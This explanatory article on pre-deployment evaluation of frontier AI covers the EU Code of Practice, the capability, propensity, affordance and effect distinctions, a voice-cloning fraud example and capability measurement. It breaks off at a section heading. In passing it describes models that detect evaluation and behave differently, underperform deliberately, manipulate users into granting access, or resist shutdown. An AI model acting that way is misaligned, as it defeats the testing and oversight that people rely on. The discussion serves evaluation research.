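# What frontier AI model evaluations must cover: capability, propensity, affordance and effect across text, images, audio, video and action

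## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and what must it cover?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer, or an outside group with access to the developer's work, runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the public can use it. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

Pre-deployment evaluations are necessary because nobody specifies in advance what a modern AI model will be able to do. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, developers feed text, images or sound into a very large network of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Researchers still understand the inner workings of these networks poorly, so the practical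 way to learn what a model does is to try it out. However, test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model turns out to be, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap".

### Models, systems and modalities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. A single general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write software, draw a picture and operate a computer, whereas a narrow AI program does one job, such as playing chess.

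The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, contains a legal category close to this one. Providers (companies that put a model on the market) have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that has a significant impact on the EU market. A model is presumed to fall into this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The experts who drafted the detailed rules for these models had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that the threshold might catch hundreds of models within a few years, in a statement at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the rules. The Commission can also designate a model individually, using criteria in the Act's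 *Recital 111* that include the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and the tools the model can access.

An AI model is one part of the product that people use. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and collected definitions from over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the terms "AI model" and "AI system" lack clear and consistent definitions. For present-day AI, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the plan of the network that uses them). A system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. By that standard, an AI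 agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, is usually a system with a general-purpose model inside it, and the European Commission classes agents this way.

The boundary between model and system has already mattered in a criminal case. Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because system-level components they had added elicited the material. The same model might never have produced it in another product. A test result likewise applies to a model in a particular set-up, so a careful evaluator records the set-up along with the score.

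A modality is a kind of data that a model can take in or give out, such as text, images, audio, video, or actions like clicking on a computer or moving a robot. What a model can do depends on which modalities it takes in and which it gives out. For example, a model that takes in speech and gives out text can transcribe a telephone call, but it would also have to give out speech to make one.

### Kinds of test, and the report on them

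The most familiar kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Because every model faces the same tasks, evaluators can compare different models or versions of one model. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm, and they change their approach as they learn what works. An uplift study is an experiment on people. One group does a task with the model's help, another does it with, for example, only the internet, and the difference between their results is what the model adds.

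Developers publish the results in a document called a system card or model card, which describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) groups its safety tests under abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both harmless and harmful ends. It also discloses that developers who use the model through its programming interface get a version with input filters and a fixed opening instruction about safety policy. Both measures are part of the system around the model, so a test without them would measure the model alone rather than the version those developers use.

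### A voice model on the telephone

Suppose a developer has trained a model that listens and speaks, and wants to know before release whether criminals could use it for telephone fraud. In one version of this fraud, the victim hears what sounds like a relative in trouble who needs money at once.

Testers might first check whether the model, given half a minute of recorded speech, can imitate the speaker's voice well enough to fool the speaker's family, and keep up the imitation while answering unexpected questions. This tests capability, which is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. A model with that ability may still refuse the request. Propensity is what a model tends to do, among the things it can do, in a given kind of situation. In this case, it includes how often the model refuses and whether a cover story about a film script changes the outcome.

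Neither finding establishes how much fraud is possible. A model that speaks only through a web page, to one user at a time, is of limited use to a gang. If the gang can connect it to a telephone line, a list of numbers and enough computing power for five thousand simultaneous calls, the gang can run a call centre without staff. The resources and opportunities that a model's setting provides are its affordances. Whether people lose money also depends on whether they believe the caller and make the transfer, and whether the bank stops it. Such a loss is an effect, a change in people, institutions or the world that results from the model's use.

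Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces a similar chain backwards, from effects in the world through a system's behaviour and affordances to its capabilities and propensities. Each link needs its own evidence, because a reassuring result at one is weak evidence about the next. For fraud, the evidence is thinnest on effects in the world. Researchers and police can point to many scams that used AI-generated content, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are. A developer who forecasts fraud losses from a new voice model therefore has little data to check the forecast against.

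### Measure 3.2 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document prepared by independent experts, uses the four terms together. Providers who sign the Code can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on July 10, 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which concerns the most advanced models. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

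Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that chapter for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Measure 3.2 requires providers to test a model for each systemic risk they have identified. The tests are meant to assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". They must be at least state of the art and use the modalities relevant to the risk. For the voice model, written questions alone would not be enough, because the fraud happens in speech.

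Because of the "and/or", the text imposes no unconditional duty to assess all four every time. Read literally, it lets a provider assess only one. Other parts of the chapter weigh against that reading. The methods must be appropriate for the model and the risk, and signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A provider that measured how well its model imitates voices, but never checked whether it refuses, would have trouble defending that choice.

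Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions. The stated aim is to find unexpected behaviours, the boundaries of what the model can do, and emergent properties, which are traits that nobody planned. A benchmark can only reveal problems that its authors thought of. Someone who talks with the voice model for an afternoon without a script might notice that it sometimes starts speaking in the tester's own voice. Questions about fraud would not have uncovered this behaviour, which would matter a good deal to an evaluation of fraud.

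Beyond this, providers may choose their methods. The examples in the measure include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies, simulations, model organisms and proxy evaluations. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. Proxy evaluations use harmless stand-ins for classified material, so that testers can gauge a model's knowledge of weapons without handling secrets. When designing their tests, providers must also take into account information that does not depend on the model, such as incident databases, market analyses, and interviews with experts or members of the public. For the voice model, this would mean learning how telephone fraudsters work today before deciding what to test.

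Two details in the chapter widen what a provider has to test:

- The word "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the ones in wide use, and those with few or no safeguards. A polite public version of the voice model is only one of the things to examine.
- The chapter applies to providers of models and not to systems, yet signatories recognise that their assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. The telephone line thus comes back into the picture even though it is no part of the model.

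Providers carry out the full assessment at least once before they place the model on the market. They run lighter tests during development and keep gathering information about the same four targets after release.

### The lists in Appendix 1.3

Appendix 1.3 of the chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk for evaluators to look for. These lists are not exhaustive, so providers may have to consider other sources.

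The list of capabilities has 14 entries, including offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, to operate autonomously, and to automate AI research. Another entry covers a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether it can tell that someone is evaluating it, which is relevant to every other test. The voice model would fall under the entries for deception, tool use (to dial) and processing multiple modalities.

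The 10 propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to "hallucinate" (present false information as fact), discriminatory bias, and "colluding" with other AI systems. The most useful for the fraud case is "lawlessness", which Samwald and colleagues define as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the model's position would have, or for the legally protected interests of those it affects. A person who telephoned pensioners and posed as their grandson to get money would be committing a crime, so a model that regularly makes such calls on request shows this propensity. Other entries fit the category less well, such as "lack of performance reliability", which could equally be a limit on capability.

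The third list has 13 entries under the title "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", but it doesn't separate the affordances from the other sources. Access to tools and computing power, scalability, and the degree of human oversight are affordances in the ordinary sense, and the number of users is one at a stretch. But the list also includes the vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect, and the balance between attackers and defenders, including the number and motivation of malicious actors. These are facts about the world outside the model. A test rig can measure how many calls the voice model handles in an hour, but a provider has to rely on the incident data and interviews described above to learn how many gangs want such a tool or how alert bank staff are.

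Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the four targets as capabilities, behavioural tendencies, operational features and real-world impacts. These terms work as a first explanation, though "operational features" is narrow for a category that ranges from computing power to criminals' motives.

Of the four targets, effects are the one on which the Code offers the least guidance. Appendix 1.3 has no list of effects. A reasonable explanation is that the appendix catalogues sources of risk, and effects are what those sources lead to. The glossary has no entry for capability, propensity, affordance or effect. The introductory lines in Appendix 1.3 roughly define propensities and affordances, but not effects. The nearest substitute is Appendix 1.1, which sets out types of risk and gives examples such as harm to public mental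 health, privacy, economic security and democratic processes. A provider could turn those into a list of effects to measure, but would have to decide alone what counts as a measurable change in, say, economic security.

### The risks that providers must always assess

Which risks these tests have to address depends on an earlier step, in which the provider identifies the systemic risks that its model poses. Four are on the list whatever else the provider finds:

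- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model helps to bring about attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design or acquire weapons.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
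- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For other risks, the provider starts with five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and decides which particular risks are systemic.

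Telephone fraud is not one of the four named risks. The best case for including it is as a form of harmful manipulation, since the description of that risk stresses conversations with several turns and victims who cannot reasonably detect the influence, and a phone call in a cloned voice involves both. Deceiving one family does not affect a large population, but making thousands of calls at once might, so the model's affordances help determine whether the risk counts as systemic.

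A provider could instead treat fraud as a risk to economic security, but fraud would then have to meet the general requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If small, cheap models already imitate voices well, the provider can argue that its frontier model adds little. Anyone who disagrees would have to focus more on the conversation than on the voice, since a stronger model may improvise better and be more persuasive when the victim hesitates. Measure 3.2 applies only to risks that the provider has identified as systemic, so if fraud is not among them, the Code does not require the provider to test for it.

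## How do capability, propensity, affordance and effect differ?

Capability, propensity, affordance and effect sit at different points on the path from a model's training to its consequences. In November 2023, Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, traced this path backward from the consequences, but it is easier to follow in the order in which things happen.

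### From training to effects

A developer chooses the training data, computing power and network design. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, and the resulting structure gives the system its capabilities and propensities. The system's behaviour depends on those two and on its affordances, and its effects on the world come from that behaviour. Decisions about security and access help determine the affordances. For example, a thief who copies the voice model's parameters can run it on rented computers without the developer's limits on calls.

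Testers mostly observe behaviour, which is not one of the Code's four targets. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the outputs a system actually produces and the context in which they occur. Testers infer capability and propensity from behaviour or, less often, from looking inside the network. Two testers can therefore watch the same conversation and disagree about what the model can do.

The chain applies to systems rather than bare models, because a prompt or an attached database can change what the system can do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that can't hack on its own but is given the documentation for a hacking tool in its opening instructions. The model can learn from the documentation as it reads, and the system may then be dangerous. Someone could do much the same to the voice model by pasting in the phone script a bank's fraud department uses.

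### Three senses of "can"

Whether the voice model "can" telephone a pensioner depends on which resources one assumes it has. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses:

- **Absolute capabilities** are all the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. The voice model has the absolute capability to conduct a fraudulent call even while its parameters lie unused on a disk, since it could do so if someone loaded it and gave it a line.
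- **Contextual capabilities** are the behaviours that it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. On the disk, it has none. On a web page that serves one user at a time, it can imitate a voice from an uploaded recording, but it cannot ring anyone.
- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. If the developer adds a web browser, the model might open an account with an internet telephone service and place the call from there. Calling is then reachable, although nobody gave the model a telephone.

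Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable one is also absolute. A tester who examined only the web page would correctly report that the model makes no calls, but the report would be out of date as soon as the model had a browser. In Sharkey and colleagues' own example, a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the sum if it can browse to an online calculator.

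Reachable capabilities are hard to determine because nobody can list every way a model might gain a new affordance, and some of those ways involve people. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, warn that highly advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. A sufficiently persuasive voice model might talk a user into connecting a telephone line. If a gang instead connects the line on its own initiative, the gang has changed the affordances, and calling becomes a contextual capability without any action by the model.

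While a model trains on a fixed dataset, it has few affordances because it can only output predictions for the data it is given, but its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. At release, its affordances jump while its absolute capabilities stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors review any proposal to change a system's affordances, which would include changes made without retraining the model.

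Stix and colleagues later divided the model's surroundings more finely, separating an affordance, such as the telephone line, from a permission, which is an authorisation to use it. A bank could give the voice model a line but permit it to ring only customers who have asked for a call. In their scheme, the deployment context is the intended use together with the environment. Appendix 1.3 of the Code has no separate entry for permissions, though its entry on human oversight partly covers them.

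### Two other ways to divide the subject

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler division into two categories. Dangerous capability evaluations measure how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations measure its propensity to do so. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Telephone fraud would probably fall short of that, but the same reasoning applies to smaller harms. The paper lists deception as a dangerous capability, with effective impersonation of a human as an example, and places resistance to malicious users under alignment. A voice-cloning test would therefore measure a dangerous capability, and a count of refusals would be an alignment result.

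Of the two results, Shevlane and colleagues give more weight to capability. They suggest that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it does not behave as its developers intend. A model with a good record of refusals would still count as highly dangerous, but the developer could use that record, along with strong controls against misuse, to justify releasing it.

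This order makes sense because propensity is much harder to establish than capability. A tester can show that the voice model can clone voices by making it do so repeatedly under favourable conditions. To show that it will behave well, the tester needs confidence about its behaviour in a huge variety of situations, most of which nobody has tried. Shevlane and colleagues mention a language agent that states that it does not object to being shut down. This statement is poor evidence of what the agent would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown.

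Shevlane and colleagues deliberately leave structural risks out of their division because these depend especially heavily on social, political and economic forces, so testing a model reveals less about them. They also exclude harm from incompetence, such as a medical model that gets doses wrong. They have no separate category for affordances, but they want models tested both with and without tools and filters, and they expect developers to adjust the deployment plan after a worrying result.

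*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, devotes far more of its scheme to effects. It divides evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or encounter its output, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

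Their example is misinformation. An evaluator can measure how likely a system is to produce false statements, but whether people believe them depends on the reader, the application, and whether a label marks the content as synthetic. Damage to public trust in the media also depends on factors such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions. For the voice model, a study of human interaction might play cloned voices to volunteers and record how many believe them. A study of systemic impact might examine whether people stop answering calls from unknown numbers, including genuine calls from hospitals. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and become visible only across a whole system. A slight loss of trust with each suspicious call could be one of them.

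Their capability layer is broader than capability in the Code's sense. It includes factual errors, stereotypes in images, filters and energy use. Some of these are propensities, which have no layer of their own. This is a problem for assessing fraud, because cloning skill and refusal rate would both count as capability results, and a low score could reflect either poor cloning or frequent refusals.

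| Target in the Code | Causal chain | Extreme-risk division | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Absolute, reachable and contextual capabilities | Dangerous capability evaluations | Capability layer |
| Propensity | Propensities | Alignment evaluations | Mostly inside the capability layer |
| Affordance | Available affordances, including guardrails | Tests with and without tools; deployment plan | Filters in the capability layer; context of use in the human interaction layer |
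| Effect | The end of the chain | Structural risks out of scope | Human interaction and systemic impact layers |

The chain matches the Code most closely because only the chain treats affordances separately. The three layers are more useful for effects because they distinguish the effect of one telephone call on a person from the effect of millions of such calls on a society.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

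Defining a capability as any behaviour a system "could exhibit" is too weak. A program that picks words at random could, by luck, produce a flawless script for a confidence trick, but we would not call it capable of fraud. Sharkey and colleagues stipulate that random behaviour does not count. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers an account of capability that explains why it does not.

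Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. The two philosophers take this idea from a long tradition of work on human abilities, but "trying" here doesn't imply will or consciousness. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Under their full definition, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions (such as prompt style and sampling method) in which, across many requests, it reliably succeeds at X if it tries.

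They propose a two-part test for trying. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so the model was not adding. With the voice model, a tester can swap the recording for one of a different speaker, which should change the voice, and then reword the request, which should not. A model that uses the same pleasant voice for everybody fails this test, even if that voice happens to resemble one of the speakers.

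A model that refuses shows why the condition about trying matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers make 1,000 requests to clone a voice. The model refuses 950 times, and in 45 of the other 50 cases it fools a listener who knows the speaker. The overall success rate is 4.5%. Harding and Sharadin would have the testers discard every output that is not an attempt, which leaves 45 successes out of 50, or 90%. The figures are related as follows:

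P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) = 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

P(attempt) measures a propensity, while P(success | attempt), the chance of success given an attempt, is evidence about capability. A system card that gave only the combined figure of 4.5% would not separate the two. A fraudster who found a wording that the model always accepts would raise P(attempt) to nearly 1 and might succeed nearly 90% of the time. The success rate could be lower, because the 50 requests the model attempted may have been unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about ability claims when a model attempts only a narrow range of requests.

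Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's preferences between its outputs. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly leaves harmful abilities intact and makes the model less likely to try to use them. They reason that the method changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, that further training easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it.

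The account does not handle a model that never tries well. Suppose refusal training is so thorough that no prompt gets the voice model to clone a voice. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and mention a possible fix, under which a model has an ability only if some action that would bring about the result is practically available to it. For a model that writes text, they suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as the action. If that probability is close to zero, the model has more or less lost the ability.

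If a model refuses every cloning request, an evaluator has no attempts to score. A little further training to remove the refusals can help. If the model quickly becomes skilful at cloning during this training, it probably had the skill already. Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained model as strictly a new model, so on their view its performance is indirect evidence about the original. The Code avoids this problem in practice because it requires providers to assess versions with few or no safeguards too.

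Filters outside the model are easier to classify. If a perfect filter blocked every cloned voice before anyone heard it, the model could still clone voices, but the product as a whole could not. In the terms of the causal chain, voice cloning would still be an absolute capability but no longer a contextual one.

### Where the targets run together

Test results do not always separate capability from propensity. A voice model that says it can't imitate real people may be describing a limit or repeating what it was trained to say. If it complies but produces a voice that resembles nobody in particular, the result is even more ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill, may have been trained to blur real voices, or may be underperforming deliberately. Substituting a recording of a different speaker shows whether the output depends on the speaker at all. But Harding and Sharadin concede that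 behaviour alone can never fully determine what an output was directed at.

Reliability is also hard to classify. The Code treats unreliability as a propensity, while Harding and Sharadin treat reliability as part of having a capability. Either can be right, depending on the cause. If the voice model loses the speaker's accent after two minutes whatever anyone does, its capability is limited, but if one extra line of instructions fixes the problem, the model had the ability and tended not to use it.

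How reliable a model must be to count as having a capability also depends on the use. A bank would not keep a voice assistant that failed on 98 out of 100 calls, but a gang making 5,000 calls at the same failure rate would succeed 100 times. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, noting that for some harmful abilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

Guardrails fall under different headings in different schemes. The Code lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among affordances and other sources of risk. Sharkey and colleagues also treat guardrails as determining affordances, but they classify a model's polite refusals as a propensity. Shevlane and colleagues treat resistance to malicious users as a matter of alignment. It helps to ask where the safeguard is. A list of forbidden voices that a separate program checks is outside the model, and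 whoever runs the system can switch it off. A learned refusal is in the model's parameters and is copied with them, although someone with a copy can train it away.

Some capabilities alter the propensities that a test is supposed to measure. One is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, which the Code lists as a capability and Shevlane and colleagues include under "situational awareness". A voice model with this ability might refuse every tester and still help a gang. Its refusals would show how it behaves in tests but would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

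Other capabilities are hard to describe without mentioning effects. Shevlane and colleagues define skill at persuasion partly as effectiveness at shaping people's beliefs, so the most direct test is to see whether people's beliefs change. The result then depends on both the model and the volunteers. Testing the same model on sceptical bank employees and on worried grandparents could produce very different estimates of its skill.

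The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects so that evaluators can measure the full range likely to be attainable. This definition suits capabilities, since the tester wants the model's best performance, but it is harder to apply to propensities because extra pressure can change the tendency being measured. A tester who tries 500 cover stories on the voice model learns whether any of them works, which is useful, but not how often the model helps an ordinary user who asks once.

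### Why keep them apart

Overlaps like these might suggest that the four labels are more trouble than they are worth. The best reason to keep them is practical: each target needs a different test, and a bad result calls for a different remedy. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) assigns auditors different work along the chain. They evaluate systems for dangerous capabilities and propensities, for example, but carry out a risk assessment for each proposed change in affordances. For the voice model, the work might divide as follows:

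- **Capability:** Testers use a version without refusals and try hard to get convincing clones. If they succeed, the developer can change the training data, weaken the cloning feature or withhold the model.
- **Propensity:** Testers send many requests in the words that real users and fraudsters would choose, and count how often the model helps. The usual remedy is more training.
- **Affordance:** Testers connect the model to a telephone system and see how many calls it can handle and which numbers it can ring. The developer can cap the calls, check customers' identities or remove the connection.
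- **Effect:** Researchers study whether people believe the calls and send money. Some remedies lie outside the developer's control, such as a delay on large transfers at the bank.

Confusing these four targets leads to the wrong fix. A cap on calls does little to stop one carefully prepared call to a company's finance director. More refusal training does little about a stolen copy of the model, since the thief can train the refusals away. If the cloned voices are poor but scam calls succeed because victims panic, better detection of cloned speech may not save much money.

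Researchers have also begun to measure propensities in their own right. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a formal model for doing so, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the Code as one reason to study propensities.

A serious objection to testing by target comes from safety engineering. Weidinger and colleagues describe an older approach in which engineers examined each component of a system separately and added up the results to assess the whole. They consider this unsuitable for complex systems in which people and software interact freely. Four separate tests of the voice model could have the same flaw. The model might clone voices only moderately well, refuse most requests, handle a modest number of calls and fool few volunteers, yet still do a lot of damage if used by a gang with a reliable cover story and a list of recently bereaved families.

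This is a good argument for adding tests of the whole arrangement, including the model, the telephone line and a person at the other end, but a weaker one for dropping the distinctions, because someone still has to work out what to fix when such a test goes badly. If a simulated call fools a volunteer, the testers can repeat it with a differently worded request, the filter switched on, a lower limit on call length, or a volunteer who has been warned about cloned voices. If one of these changes stops the fraud, the developer has a place to start looking for a fix.

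## How is capability measured?

Evaluators usually measure a capability by running a benchmark and reporting the share of tasks the model gets right. That share depends on the tasks as much as on the model. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. Nobody can tell from this average whether the model will solve a particular problem in the set, let alone one from elsewhere.

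Benchmarks with the same label can also give very different results. A smaller relative of that model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, both tests of mathematical reasoning. The OlymMATH Hard problems are much harder, so a reader who saw only one score might reach a different conclusion about whether the model can reason than a reader who saw only the other.

### A formula for ability and difficulty

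Psychologists faced the same problem with exams. Their solution, item response theory, is to estimate the ability of the person separately from the difficulty of each question. In a common version, the two-parameter logistic model, the probability of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* explains the symbols as follows:

- P is the probability that the test taker succeeds at the task.
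- θ (theta) is the test taker's ability.
- b is the difficulty of the task, on the same scale as θ.
- a is the task's discrimination, a positive number that sets how sharply the chance of success changes when ability passes difficulty.

Here, exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the voice model has an ability of 2 at imitating speakers, and copying a calm speaker from a clean recording has a difficulty of 1. With a = 1, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. A speaker with a heavy cold on a bad line might have a difficulty of 3, which lowers the chance to 0.27. When difficulty equals ability, the chance is always 0.5. A larger a makes the chance fall more sharply as difficulty rises past ability. With a = 3, the chances for these two speakers become 0.95 and 0.05.

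Researchers traditionally estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together, from the answers of many test takers. This works well for people, since one year's pupils are much like the next year's, but less well for AI models, because the set of models changes every few months and the estimates change with it. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by judging difficulty from the task itself.

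### Rating tasks on 18 scales

The ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels") rates every task on 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to "5+". Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the task is and how long it takes, since a task may be easy for a model because its training data included something similar, or hard only because it combines ten simple sums. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

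The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each task using written descriptions and examples of every level. Zhou and colleagues applied this to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, agreement between GPT-4o and the group's consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.
2. The model under test answers the questions, and the researchers plot its success rate at each level of each scale. At each level, they count only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a failure in chemistry, say, is not really a failure in logic.
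3. They fit a logistic curve to each plot. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. For each model, they train a small predictor that takes the 19 numbers for a new question and gives the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

An ability estimated in this way should not change when someone adds harder questions to the test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in a preprint of the paper with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The model got 62% of a set of natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If the set contained 500 copies of each of its hardest questions, the score would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

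Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models using a measure called AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that a model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks that the predictor had not seen and 0.75 for benchmarks that it had not seen. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

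Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is neither a share of correct predictions nor a result for new tasks. The 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks is probably the most relevant figure for a release decision, because what users ask of a model after release resembles an unfamiliar benchmark more than a familiar one. A score of 0.75 makes the predictions useful but far from certain.

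Evaluators can also use the ratings to check the benchmarks themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 20 benchmarks both covered a wide range of difficulty in the abilities it claimed to measure and made few other demands. For example, MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mostly measured whether a model could pick out the relevant details from the information it was given. This matters for safety tests too, because a model may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge when the documents are long, and a determined user can cut them into shorter pieces.

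ADeLe cannot yet assess the voice model, because all 18 scales are for text. It leaves out an existing category for processing sound because that category did not apply to language models. Someone would have to write a scale for imitating voices, perhaps with "reads a fixed sentence in the speaker's voice" at level 1 and "answers a suspicious daughter's questions over a poor line" at level 5. The battery also has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The method would need harder questions to find the limits of models from late 2026.

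### Getting the model to do its best

Any estimate of ability will be too low if elicitation stops short of the model's best work. Testers can carry it out in stages.

Evaluators can begin by removing refusals, ideally by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training or other safeguards. Without one, they must decide how to score refusals, and that decision can change the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model, released in September 2026, on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical skills involved in creating a biological threat. The threshold for concern was 80%, the experts' score. Astra scored 63%, below the threshold, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct. These figures work out at 38 right answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals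 out of its scores. Applying that rule here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

A helpful-only version can score lower than the ordinary model. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations would change the function of a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, where 1 is a perfect score. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible if the aim is to find out what the model can do.

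The next step is prompting. Testers write clearer instructions, add worked examples, study the failures and try again. They might ask the voice model to list a speaker's habits of speech before imitating them. Then they can add tools and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it run programs, keep notes or share work among several copies of itself. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser, standard tools for finding faults, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break in.

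The time a model is given also affects the result. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. A test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Technical limits can also distort a result. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 5.5% on a test of recent software flaws. According to a footnote, the test cut the model off after 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

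Finally, testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This usually takes more work than rewriting a prompt, but it is a fair test if the people who might misuse the model could do the same. A gang could fine-tune the voice model on recordings of bank staff if it had a copy of the model's parameters, but not if it could only use the model through a web page.

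OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on capability, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal more. Elicitation has no obvious end point, so evaluators need a rule for how much is enough.

### How much elicitation the Code requires

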